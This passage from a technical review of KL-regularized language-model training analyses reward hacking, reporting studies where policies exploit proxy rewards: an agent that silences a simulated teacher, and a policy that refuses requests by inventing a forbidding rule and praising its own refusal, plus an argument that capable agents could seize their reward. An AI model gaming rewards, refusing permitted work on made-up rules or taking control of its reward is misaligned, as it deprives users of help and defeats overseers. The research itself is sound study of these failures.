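The two teams measured different things. Omura and colleagues mainly scored single answers, and sharpening improves those scores if the model's high-probability responses tend to be correct. Slocum and colleagues report their largest gain on problems where almost every attempt fails and a checker can recognize the rare success. The losses they report on easy and medium GSM8K problems are consistent with Omura and colleagues' finding that sharpening generally improved repeated sampling on a random set of GSM8K problems. Omura and colleagues also found a benefit from flattening on HumanEval, where the best model beyond 100 attempts had h = 1.1c.

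Users can flatten a sharpened model by raising the token temperature when they sample from it, which complicates the comparison. On GSM8K, standard DPO usually had its best coverage at a token temperature of 0.5, while the model with h = 0.8c did best at 1 when the number of attempts was large. On MMLU-Pro, sharper models lost less accuracy as the token temperature rose, so they gave more varied responses at the same accuracy. Some of H-DPO's benefit may therefore come from sharpening the distribution over whole responses instead of the distribution over each token.

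### Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation

Changing h and c affects good and bad responses alike. Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, by GX-Chen and colleagues, flattens the target only among responses that score well. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of responses from the current policy and score them.
2. Pick out the responses whose reward is at least a threshold τ.
3. Among these, choose the one that the reference makes most likely. This is the anchor, z.
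4. Replace the reward of every response above the threshold with r(z) + β · (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)).
5. Leave all other rewards unchanged and carry out the usual KL-regularized update.

The added reward exactly offsets a good response's rarity under the reference. Putting it into the standard formula for the target gives

π_ref(y) · exp(new reward/β) = π_ref(z) · exp(r(z)/β)

The right-hand side does not depend on y, so every response above the threshold gets the same probability. In effect, α is 0 above the threshold and 1 below it, and differences in reward above the threshold also have no effect on the probabilities.

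Suppose answers A and B are both correct, with a reward of 1, and the reference gives A a probability of 30% and B a probability of 0.3%. The standard target keeps A 100 times as likely as B for any β. At β = 0.1, the method makes A the anchor and raises B's reward to 1 + 0.1 × ln 100, or 1.46. That multiplies B's odds relative to A by e^4.6, or about 100, so the two become equally likely. If B's original reward were 0.9 and the threshold 0.8, its new reward would still be 1.46. A developer who wants to preserve the difference between rewards of 0.9 and 1 has to set the threshold between them.

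The correction applies only to responses that the policy has sampled. If training never produces B, there is no reward to raise.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested the method in the open-ended chat experiment with Qwen3-1.7B described earlier. They set the threshold at an upper percentile of each batch's rewards. One reward model supplied the training reward, and a second scored responses to held-out prompts. The baselines are GRPO and RLOO, the two standard RL methods from that experiment. "Reverse" and "forward" refer to the KL penalty.

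| Training | Training reward | Held-out reward | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning | Distinct kinds of answer in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| Mode Anchored, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| Mode Anchored, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

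RLOO earned the highest training reward. Neither version of the new method restored the variety of meaning that the untrained model had. The forward version clearly led on held-out reward and on the number of distinct kinds of answer, while the reverse version's leads on both were within about 1 to 1.5 standard errors. Held-out reward rose without a matching rise in training reward, which is the opposite of what over-optimization would produce. However, both reward models come from the same developer and may share some errors.

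The other test was molecule design, using a chemical language model that writes molecules as strings of text. The reward combined predicted binding to a protein with drug-likeness and ease of synthesis. Within a budget of 10,000 evaluations, the method found 6,834 distinct molecules with rewards above 0.80, compared with 6,569 for REINVENT, an established RL method. On a variant that restricted the chemistry to one type of reaction, it found 5,635 and REINVENT found 5,433. Across two tasks, two reward thresholds and three settings of a tuning parameter, the method found more of these high-reward molecules on average in 9 of 12 comparisons, though often by less than the variation between runs. It did not consistently find a broader range of structures. On the first task, it found 59 structurally distinct clusters, compared with 67 for REINVENT.

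### Dividing rewards by frequency

Sinha and colleagues attribute collapse to likelier answers being reinforced more often. Their correction, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by the outcome's current probability, estimated from how often it appears in the sampled group. If one correct answer appears 12 times in a group of 16 and another appears 3 times, their rewards of 1 become 1.33 and 5.33, so each answer contributes a total of 16 to the update.

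Without a KL penalty, the stable policy gives each outcome a probability proportional to its reward. As at α = 0, the policy doesn't depend on the reference, but its probabilities grow linearly with reward instead of exponentially, so an outcome with twice the reward is only twice as likely. Adding a KL penalty pulls the policy back toward the reference.

The method assumes that rewards are non-negative and arrive only at the end. It also assumes that outcomes recur often enough to count, so it suits final answers much better than essays, where no two samples match. It doesn't work with RL methods that learn from a separate network's value estimates.

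On three reasoning tasks with many valid answers, the share of valid answers recovered was higher than with GRPO, rising from 16% to 44%, from 32% to 90% and from 10% to 61%. The results were sensitive to settings. On the first task, with the lower limit on the estimated frequencies held fixed, recovery was 18% with groups of 4, 44% with groups of 16 and 26% with groups of 32.

Sinha and colleagues also report large gains over REINVENT on the two molecule tasks. On the restricted task, their method found 1,478 high-reward molecules, while REINVENT found 1. GX-Chen and colleagues found more than 5,000 on that task using REINVENT with twice the budget. The two REINVENT baselines evidently had different set-ups, so the papers' gains can't be compared.

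### Maximizing entropy under a quality constraint

In *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026) look for the highest-entropy policy whose average reward is at least that of the standard target. When this reward constraint binds, the solution is proportional to exp(r(y)/β), which is the case α = 0. A second version also limits the KL divergence from the reference and gives an α between 0 and 1, so it can flatten the reference but not sharpen it.

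In practice, they set the coefficients by hand instead of solving for the values that would meet the constraints, so the promised quality is not guaranteed. With their main settings, the second version's loss on preference pairs is identical to that of Soft Preference Learning with h = 0.014 and c = 0.01, or α = 0.71. Any difference between the two methods in these experiments therefore comes from the choice of coefficients or from noise.

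The difference was sometimes large. On Llama-3.1-8B, standard training scored 7.80 out of 10 on a chat benchmark, Soft Preference Learning scored 6.71, the version with a KL limit scored 7.31, and the version without one scored 7.84. Soft Preference Learning also had the lowest diversity on that model, although its diversity was higher than standard training's on the other three models.

In RL on mathematics problems, Pan and colleagues at first saw entropy grow too much and reward fall sharply, because the objective favored entropy even when the answers were wrong. They fixed this by applying the entropy-raising term only to correct responses. Single-attempt accuracy then stayed close to that of standard training, and the chance of at least one success in many attempts was higher, especially on harder problems.

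### When a high score marks an exploit

All of these methods rely on the proxy reward to identify good responses. The earlier example prompt has four responses: a usual good answer (reference probability 0.60, proxy reward 1), an unusual good answer (0.05, 1), a poor answer (0.34, 0) and an exploit (0.01, 3). The table applies each method's exact solution to this prompt, starting from standard training with β = 1 or β = 0.1.

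| Method | Unusual good, β = 1 | Exploit, β = 1 | Mean true reward, β = 1 | Exploit, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 5.9% | 8.7% | 0.77 | over 99.9% |
| Soft Preference Learning, h doubled | 13.8% | 16.7% | 0.61 | over 99.9% |
| H-DPO, h halved | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.94 | over 99.9% |
| Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, τ = 1 | 31.2% | 31.2% | 0.62 | 33.3% |
| Inverse probability scaling, no KL penalty | 20% | 60% | 0.40 | 60% |
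| Entropy maximization, reward constraint only | 25% | 25% | 0.50 | over 99.9% |

At β = 1, every method that makes the unusual good answer more common also makes the exploit more common. Doubling h roughly doubles the share of each. Halving h makes both less common, but only because a good answer is already the most common one. At β = 0.1, the exploit is the most common answer, and it remains so at any h because changing h cannot alter the ranking.

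Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation cancels the low reference probability that limited the exploit. Reference probabilities cancel for every answer above the threshold, so an exploit a million times rarer than the anchor under the reference would end up just as common as the anchor, and sharpening the reference would not help. But the method also removes the exploit's reward advantage, which is why it reduces the exploit's share from nearly all of the probability to a third when β = 0.1. If many exploits but few good answers scored above the threshold, the exploits would get most of the probability.

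Inverse probability scaling has a similar effect during training. An exploit that appears once in a group of 16 has its reward multiplied by 16. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that greater diversity can preserve undesirable outputs if the reward favours them or penalizes them too little.

Entropy maximization counts the exploit's proxy reward toward the quality constraint. Standard training at β = 1 gives an average proxy reward of 1.03, while choosing uniformly among the four responses gives 1.25 because the exploit scores 3. The uniform policy therefore meets the constraint, although half of its responses are worthless. Restricting the entropy term to correct responses, as Pan and colleagues did, helps only if the checker rejects the exploit.

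Splitting the penalty does offer one remedy, raising c. For any h, the usual good answer overtakes the exploit at a c of about 0.49 and the unusual one at about 1.24, the same values as for α at β = 1. At h = 0.1, however, the usual answer has nearly all the probability by the time c reaches 1.24.

Raising the threshold in Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation is less useful. With τ = 2, only the exploit qualifies and becomes its own anchor, so its reward does not change. The target is then the standard one, which does not boost the unusual good answer.

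## How rare responses in the reference allow reward hacking

Under KL-regularized training, an exploit becomes common only if its extra reward exceeds the penalty for producing it. This penalty grows only logarithmically with the response's rarity under the reference. Whether sharpening the reference adds protection depends on which responses the reference already favours and where their probabilities come from.

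### What an exploit costs

A policy that always gives the response y incurs a KL penalty of β · log[1/π_ref(y)]. At β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.69 points of reward if the reference produces y once in a thousand tries and 1.38 if it produces y once in a million. If the reward model overrates an exploit by 2 points, switching to it increases the regularized objective in both cases.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, work out a simple case. The reference gives a good output most of the time and a bad one with total probability ε, and an automated judge scores every bad output γ points above the good one. By the earlier formula for ties, bad outputs make up more than half of the target policy when

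β < γ / log[(1 − ε)/ε]

With γ = 1 and ε = 0.001, the threshold is 0.145. Bad outputs make up 13% of the target at β = 0.2 and 96% at β = 0.1. Reducing ε to one in a million only halves the threshold, to 0.072. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) likewise finds that the effect of errors in a proxy reward grows exponentially as the KL penalty weakens.

Rare errors are also hard to find by testing. Suppose the true reward is 0 for the good output and −1 for a bad one. When ε = 0.001, the judge's average error on samples from the reference is then only 0.002 points, so it looks accurate. Dandapanthula and colleagues bound the number of expert labels needed to correct the judge if each label fixes only the output it is attached to. With 1,000 different bad outputs, their bounds imply that even 1.8 million labelled samples from the reference would probably miss enough of them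 for hacking to continue under strong optimization. About 20,000 labels would suffice if the samples came from a distribution that covers every policy training might produce under rewards close to the judge's. In their experiments on clinical notes and flattery, correcting the judge with such samples reduced reward hacking, while correcting it with samples from the base model did not. Samples from a sharpened reference would contain even fewer of the rare errors.

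### When sharpening raises the price

Sharpening changes the price of always giving y, measured in nats, from log[1/π_ref(y)] to

α · log[1/π_ref(y)] + log C

where C is again the sum of π_ref(y)^α over all responses. C is below 1 when α is above 1, so the second term is a discount that every response receives. The price rises for responses with a reference probability below C^(1/(α−1)) and falls for those above it. At α = 2, this threshold is simply C, the probability that two independent samples from the reference are identical.

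In the earlier four-response example, C is 0.48 at α = 2. The exploit's reference probability was 0.01, which is below C, so sharpening raised its negative log-probability from 4.6 to 8.5 nats. Suppose instead that the exploit is the most likely response, with a probability of 0.60, and that the usual good answer has 0.34, the unusual good answer 0.05 and the poor answer 0.01. The rewards are the same as before and β = 1. Sharpening to α = 2 then lowers the exploit's negative log-probability from 0.51 to 0.28 nats and raises the usual good answer's from 1.08 to 1.42 nats.

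| α | Usual good | Unusual good | Poor | Exploit | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 10.2% | 3.8% | 75.7% | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 8.9% | 3.4% | 0.6% | 87.2% | 0.12 |
| 1 | 7.0% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 91.8% | 0.08 |
| 2 | 4.2% | 0.1% | below 0.1% | 95.7% | 0.04 |

Sharpening now lowers true reward and flattening raises it, but the exploit is the most common response at every α in the table. A larger β doesn't solve the problem either, because at α = 1 it can reduce the exploit's share only to 60%, its share under the reference. The developer would have to correct the reward or choose a different reference.

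Flattery and padding may be exploits of this kind. People write both, and earlier preference training may have taught a model to produce them by default. A developer would have to measure how often a particular reference produces them before knowing whether sharpening would help.

Sharpening the reference can also make an exploit more likely because the exploit always uses the same words. Suppose the reference gives a stock reply once in a thousand tries and otherwise gives a good answer, spread evenly over a million wordings. Squaring the probabilities gives the stock reply a weight of 10⁻⁶ and each good wording a weight of about 10⁻¹², so the million good wordings together also have a weight of about 10⁻⁶. The stock reply's share therefore rises from 0.1% to about 50% before any reward is applied. This preference for fixed wordings, described earlier, matters here because many exploits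 are stock texts, such as an empty reply or a standard refusal.

*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) applies the rule for equal rewards to a pass-or-fail checker that accepts some wrong answers. On each prompt, only α changes the reference's ratio of false passes to correct answers in the exact target. If an accepted wrong answer and the correct answer split the passes 10–90 under the reference, α = 2 makes the split about 1–99. A 60–40 split becomes 69–31.

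### Why an imitator gives probability to things people never do

Developers usually trust the reference because it imitates human text. In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) question whether a policy that stays close to an imitator also stays close to the people being imitated.

The two kinds of closeness differ because KL divergence is not symmetric. Training the reference as a predictor minimizes KL(people ‖ reference), an average over what people write. If people never perform some act and the reference gives it a probability of 1%, this error adds only 0.01 nats to the training loss. A policy that performs the act every time is infinitely far from people, but the KL penalty depends only on its distance from the reference, which is 4.6 nats.

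More careful prediction doesn't remove such errors. Cohen and colleagues analyse an idealized imitator that uses Bayes' rule to weight many hypotheses about how the demonstrator behaves. Hypotheses that have made the same predictions so far can make different ones in a new kind of situation. The imitator can't rule out those that predict strange behaviour, because it has seen no evidence against them. An RL agent can then seek out that behaviour.

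The formal version uses Solomonoff induction, in which every hypothesis is a computer program and a program of n bits has a prior weight of 2^(−n). Simple behaviour therefore starts with more weight than complicated behaviour. Let K(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes x. Suppose an event E happens for the first time, U is the utility function that the agent maximizes, and v is any value below the best achievable. The theorem says that some policy achieves more than v while its total KL divergence from the imitator, in bits, stays below

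K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ) + d

Here ξ is the probability that the imitator assigned to the history so far, and d is a small constant that covers the code for searching through plans.

The proof builds a set of hypotheses that the imitator cannot reject:

1. Take any program that predicts the demonstrator. Write a variant that makes the same predictions until E occurs and then predicts the actions of a policy that achieves more than v.
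2. The variant needs only Δ more bits, where Δ is the sum above, so its prior weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.
3. Until E occurs, the two programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data changes the ratio of their weights.
4. After E, these variants together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. The imitator therefore gives the high-reward policy's actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the policy itself gives them, which limits the divergence to Δ bits.

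If Δ is 200 bits, the high-reward policy's KL divergence from the reference is at most 139 nats over the rest of the agent's life, or an average of 0.00014 nats per token over a million tokens. The agent can also imitate people until a suitable event occurs, which adds almost no KL divergence, and then use its whole KL budget.

The bound depends only indirectly on the amount of training data. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened before, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows extremely slowly. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

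The theorem shows that a policy can get high reward with little KL divergence from the reference, which is harmful only if the highest-reward policies behave badly. Cohen and colleagues argue for that premise separately, partly on the grounds that a very capable agent could get the most reward by taking control of how its reward is set. Solomonoff induction is also impossible to compute, so the result applies to real language models only by analogy. KL divergence is still a better constraint than total variation distance, another common measure of how far apart two distributions are. A limit on total variation would let an agent move probability directly to its highest-reward actions, including ones to which the reference gives zero probability. If the KL divergence is finite, those actions still have zero probability.

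### A teacher that says nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral-8x7B, a language model without instruction tuning. An RL agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation and Mixtral wrote the student's. A separate sentiment classifier scored how positive the student's replies were, from 0 to 1, and this score was the reward. Mixtral also served as the reference policy.

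They had trouble tuning a fixed KL coefficient. A low coefficient had little effect once the agent found a good enough strategy, and a high one kept the agent from learning at all. They therefore built a policy that could not exceed a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation. They ran three experiments with the 20-nat budget and four with the 10-nat budget, and discarded one of the four because the agent had not learned to earn much reward.

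With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to have the teacher say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and the classifier scored an empty reply as neutral, which gave a reward of 0.5. The agent used much of its budget early to establish the silence. Continuing it used little more, because a model that predicts text assigns high probability to a pattern continuing. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more rewards into the conversation. With 10 nats, it used most of its budget trying to force complete silence but could not.

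GPT-3.5 then compared pairs of transcripts. It preferred the untrained model to the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time. It also preferred the 10-nat agent to the 20-nat agent 82% of the time.

With a KL budget of 10 nats, a policy can consistently do what the reference does in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations includes a teacher who repeatedly gives no reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the policy was closer to the reference than to the people the reference imitates. They also doubled the length of the conversations while keeping the total budget fixed, which halved the budget per token. Empty replies stayed about as frequent with 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. A policy's behaviour can therefore change substantially even when the KL divergence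 per token is low.

The experiment shows an agent incurring a KL penalty once to enter a simple pattern, then continuing it with little further penalty. It does not confirm every step of the theory, because the theorem relies on high-reward policies being simple to describe, whereas silence is simple for reasons unrelated to this reward.

### A pessimistic reference

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic reference, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any plausible hypothesis about the demonstrator. Suppose three hypotheses explain the data equally well and give an action probabilities of 20%, 5% and 0%. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages these to 8.3%, so a policy that always takes the action has a KL divergence of about 2.5 nats from the imitator. The pessimistic reference gives the action a probability of 0, so no policy with a finite KL divergence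 from it can take the action.

If the true description of the demonstrator is among the plausible hypotheses, the pessimistic reference never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. Every log-ratio in the KL divergence is then at least as large as it would be with the demonstrator as the reference, so a policy within 10 nats of the pessimistic reference is also within 10 nats of the demonstrator. A lenient enough plausibility test keeps the true description in the set with any desired probability. Cohen and colleagues summarize the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

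Because hypotheses disagree, the lowest probabilities add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the agent asks a person for help. Some of the same researchers had earlier proved that the chance of asking approaches zero over time. However, nobody knows how to compute such a reference for a large language model. An ensemble of models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to rely on one where a failure could be catastrophic, because it might leave out an important hypothesis. The method would also limit how far an agent could improve on human behaviour.

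### Would sharpening have the same effect?

The formulas suggest that sharpening would be a poor substitute for pessimism, even though it also makes unlikely actions less likely. Neither Cohen and colleagues nor the other works discussed here test this.

In the example with three hypotheses, squaring the averaged probabilities for the action and its alternative, then renormalizing, lowers the action's probability from 8.3% to 0.8%. The KL penalty for taking the action rises from 2.5 to 4.8 nats instead of becoming infinite, because a power of a positive probability is never zero. Sharpening also uses only the average, so it treats an action that people take 8.3% of the time the same as one that averages 8.3% because the hypotheses disagree. It also raises the probability of the reference's most likely actions, possibly above the demonstrator's, which removes the guarantee.

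Sharpening can reduce the KL divergence needed to continue an established pattern. Suppose the first silent reply has a probability of 1 in 1,000, and each one after that has a probability of 0.9. Sharpening each step with α = 2 raises the KL divergence needed for the first silent reply from 6.9 to 13.8 nats. But it also raises the probability of each later one from 0.9 to 0.988, which lowers the divergence needed for each from 0.105 to 0.012 nats.

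| Further silent replies | Total cost, α = 1 | Total cost, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.0 nats | 14.1 nats |
| 74 | 14.7 nats | 14.7 nats |
| 200 | 28.0 nats | 16.3 nats |

A sharper reference raises the KL penalty for short episodes of silence and lowers it for long ones. Sharpening the distribution over whole transcripts, rather than at each step separately, could favour silence even more, because there is only one silent transcript but many possible conversations.

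The theorem also holds after sharpening, but with a weaker bound. If the high-reward policy always takes the same action in a given situation, raising the imitator's probabilities to the power α multiplies the bound by at most α, since the log C term can only reduce it. With α = 2, a bound of 139 nats becomes 278. This protects against an agent with a fixed budget between those two values, but the bound still doesn't rise directly with the amount of training data.

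### When reward errors have heavy tails

The size of the largest reward errors matters, as does the rarity of the responses that trigger them. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and focuses on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than e^(−ct) for every c > 0, so a normal distribution has a light tail and a power law has a heavy one.

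By the theorem, if rewards under the reference have a heavy tail, there are policies with arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference. We can construct one by raising the total probability of responses with rewards above a threshold t to c/t. These responses add at least c to the average reward, and the KL divergence is roughly (c/t) · log[1/P(reward > t)]. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks to zero as t increases.

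The table shows how much KL divergence it takes to raise the average reward by at least 10 points in this way, for one heavy-tailed and one light-tailed reward distribution.

| Threshold t | Share of extreme responses | Cost if P(reward > t) = t⁻³ | Cost if P(reward > t) = e^(−t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10 nats |

With the power law, the policy gets almost all its extra reward from responses it hardly ever gives. If the extreme rewards come from errors, true quality stays about the same as the reference's. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Under the power law, Z is infinite at every β, so the target policy doesn't exist. A real model has finitely many responses, so Z is finite, but a few extreme errors can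 dominate it.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error and the true reward are independent and both have light tails, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the target policy's true reward grows without limit as β approaches 0.

The low-KL policies in the first theorem exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think these policies are more likely to cause problems when developers fix the total KL divergence, as they did in early human-feedback training by adjusting β. When the total is fixed, a policy can increase its proxy reward by making its exploits more extreme and giving up some quality elsewhere.

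### How heavy are the tails of real reward models?

To test whether reward model scores are light-tailed, Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They also scored 16,000 texts written by Llama 2 7B Chat with Starling. The smaller model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's texts both looked approximately normal, and therefore light-tailed. The tail of Starling's scores on random tokens was ambiguous.

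Random samples rarely reach the extremes, so the researchers also searched for high-scoring texts with an algorithm that changes tokens to raise the reward. The best text scored 2.24, compared with an average of −0.33 for Llama's own output, and had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama. A policy that produced this text 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama and gain only 0.026 points of average reward. At β = 0.1, the penalty would be 1.3 points, about fifty times the gain. This penalty is already enough to deter an exploit this improbable, so sharpening the reference would not help. A stronger search might still find a more probable or higher-scoring exploit.

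Sharpening would generally not make a heavy tail light. If α = 2 squares the tail probabilities in the power-law example, t⁻³ becomes t⁻⁶, which is still a power law. The required KL divergence rises from 0.15 to 0.36 nats at a threshold of 1,000, and from 0.0003 to 0.0007 nats at 1,000,000. More sharpening raises it at each threshold, but it still goes to zero as the threshold rises. This may fail if the extreme rewards are spread over a number of responses that grows exponentially with the reward, because sharpening lowers the probability of each of those responses separately.

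Limiting the reward is a more direct solution. With a reward between 0 and 1, no error can exceed 1 point, however rare it is. But this has a drawback when extreme outcomes matter. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, a trading agent would ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one if both received the minimum reward.

Light tails do not rule out ordinary reward hacking, because a real reward model's errors probably depend on the quality of the answer. Suppose the model is accurate for very good and very bad answers but makes large random errors on mediocre ones. Even if its errors average to zero at every level of quality, the highest scores will go to mediocre answers. Sharpening helps here only if the reference makes the overrated mediocre answers less likely than the good ones.

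### Training without a reference

At α = 0, every response has the same price, so an exploit's rarity gives no protection. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, tested this case by replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus. They trained Pythia models with 1 billion and 2.8 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using a learned reward model. GPT-4o-mini judged how often the summaries beat reference summaries written by people. (The bonus was divided by the length of the response, so β was not quite constant.)

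| Model | Regularization | Learning rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | None, before RL | – | Win rate of 30–35% |
| 1B | KL penalty, well tuned | 10⁻⁶ | Win rate of about 50–55% |
| 1B | Entropy bonus | 10⁻⁶ | Over-optimized at every bonus tested |
| 1B | Entropy bonus | 10⁻⁷ | Reasonably good, but so was no bonus, at about 50% |
| 2.8B | KL penalty | 10⁻⁶ | Strong results |
| 2.8B | Entropy bonus | 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁸ | Severely over-optimized, no better than before RL |

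The larger model became over-optimized even at a learning rate 20 times lower than the one at which the KL penalty worked. Entropy fell and then stabilized in the successful runs, but rose in the over-optimized ones. A high-entropy policy can produce varied nonsense that the reward model scores highly, and the α = 0 target permits this.

Low learning rates helped the smaller model because training started from the supervised model, which still determined which responses the policy sampled at first. This protection weakened as the policy moved away from the supervised model. Without a KL penalty, the divergence between them rose almost linearly. The two models ended with nearly the same divergence, but only the larger one collapsed, so no single KL value separated safe training from collapse.

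Rewarding low entropy prevented over-optimization in the smaller model at the higher learning rate, but the larger model either stopped learning or still over-optimized. A policy can also have low entropy because it has settled on an exploit.

Removing the reference is less dangerous when training uses a fixed set of responses. Çağatan and Akgün show that SimPO, a method that learns from preference pairs without a reference, comes from essentially the same entropy-based objective. SimPO worked well at a low learning rate, probably in part because it compares only responses in the dataset. But at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, at which DPO worked, SimPO also over-optimized the smaller Pythia model.

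The experiments compare α = 0 with α = 1 and do not test whether values above 1 give further protection. The results were also sensitive to the KL coefficient, as one run did well and another that differed only in that coefficient was over-optimized.

### Does a larger KL coefficient prevent hacking?

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) is the best-known early study of the problem. They created a "gold" reward to stand for true quality and trained smaller proxies to imitate it. As policies moved further from the reference, gold reward rose and then fell, while proxy reward kept improving. Adding a KL penalty did not measurably improve gold reward.

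Liu, Yu and colleagues found a similar result in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). They trained a 14-billion-parameter judge to imitate the scores of a gold judge, gpt-oss-120b. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B against the smaller judge with KL coefficients of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. All five policies showed similar reward hacking when the gold judge scored them.

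A rough calculation suggests why even β = 0.1 may have been too small. Their RL method, GRPO, divides rewards by the standard deviation within each group of responses. An exploit that scores one standard deviation above the group's average could therefore offset the penalty for about 10 nats of divergence at β = 0.1, and 100 nats at β = 0.01. Ten nats was enough for Cohen and colleagues' agent to make its teacher mostly silent. Much larger coefficients might prevent the hacking, but they would also limit genuine improvement.

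Liu and colleagues also trained policies against judges that reason before scoring, without a KL penalty. One policy learned to refuse the request, invent a rule that forbade it and then praise its own refusal. Even the gold judge gave these replies high scores. The same strategy won about 90% of comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash on a creative-writing benchmark judged by GPT-4.1. It is a fixed pattern that works on many prompts, so the KL penalty against a reference might be large for starting it but small for continuing it, as with the teacher's silence.

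A strong penalty can preserve false passes that training would otherwise remove. Li and colleagues trained a tiny transformer on single-digit multiplication with a checker that also accepted certain wrong answers. In the starting model, 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one of 64 prompts, training without a penalty lowered this share to about 2.5%, because updates from the other prompts made the shared network less likely to give that answer. Raising β to 0.3 brought the share back to its starting level and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. When all 64 prompts accepted the same wrong answer, this correction was absent. The share then rose to 16% on average in the main experiment, with large differences between runs, and much higher with other training methods. A penalty toward the reference helps only if the reference's mix of right and wrong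 answers is better than the mix training would reach without the penalty.

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) try to keep the policy where the reward is accurate rather than near the reference. They argue that exploits often sit on narrow peaks of the proxy reward, where a small change in the response would lower the score sharply. Their method penalizes large gradients, which steers training toward flatter regions. It outperformed a KL penalty in summarization and in mathematics with either rule-based rewards or a language-model judge. Their theory assumes continuous actions and does not cover errors that are broad and flat, such as when a reward model consistently overrates padding.

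## What a sharp reference puts out of reach

A response with probability p takes an average of 1/p independent draws to appear. Because the KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of a response's rarity, a modest extra reward can restore the odds of a response that sharpening has made a thousand times rarer. But reward can't make a response appear sooner if it has never been sampled, and its first appearance now takes a thousand times as many draws on average. Best-of-N and reinforcement learning both find good responses by sampling, so a sharp reference can hurt them more than one would expect from the target policy alone.

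### Counting draws

In the earlier four-response example, the reference gives the usual good answer 60% of the time, the unusual good answer 5%, the poor answer 34% and the exploit 1%. The table shows what happens when we sample from this reference before applying any reward.

| | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait for the unusual good answer | 7.5 draws | 20 draws | 191 draws |
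| Average wait for the exploit | 17 draws | 100 draws | 4,782 draws |
| Chance of seeing the unusual good answer in 16 draws | 90% | 56% | 8% |
| Chance of seeing the exploit in 16 draws | 63% | 15% | 0.3% |

Sharpening changes the average wait for an answer with probability p from 1/p to C/p^α, where C is again the sum of all the probabilities, each raised to the power α. The wait grows more for the exploit than for the unusual answer because the exploit was rarer before sharpening.

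The longer wait matters most when the usual answer is wrong. Suppose the usual answer fails a program's tests and only the unusual one passes. At least one of sixteen attempts then passes 56% of the time with the original reference and 8% of the time with the sharpened one. Flattening to α = 0.5 raises the figure to 90%. This effect explains Soft Preference Learning's gains from repeated sampling on hard problems.

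### The coverage coefficient

With a perfect checker, more draws make up for a longer wait. With an imperfect reward model, more draws also turn up more of its errors. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, work out how well any method can do when it can only sample from the reference and score the samples. They compare its results with those of some better policy, the comparator π_c, and measure how well the reference covers that policy with a coverage coefficient:

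W = E[π_c(y)/π_ref(y)]

The average is over the comparator's responses. If the comparator always gives the same response, W is 1/p, the average wait for that response.

A sharper reference covers some good policies better and others much worse, because the coefficient W depends on the comparator as well as the reference. In the example, sharpening to α = 2 lowers W from 1.7 to 1.3 for a comparator that always gives the usual good answer. W rises from 20 to 191 for one that always gives the unusual answer, and from 5.4 to 48 for one that gives each answer half the time.

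Let ε be the reward model's root-mean-square error over samples from the reference. Huang and colleagues prove that, for any selection method and any W of at least 16, there are cases where the method's average true reward is at least ¼ · ε · √W below the comparator's. More sampling can't close this gap, because the reward model's scores don't distinguish the good responses from the overrated ones.

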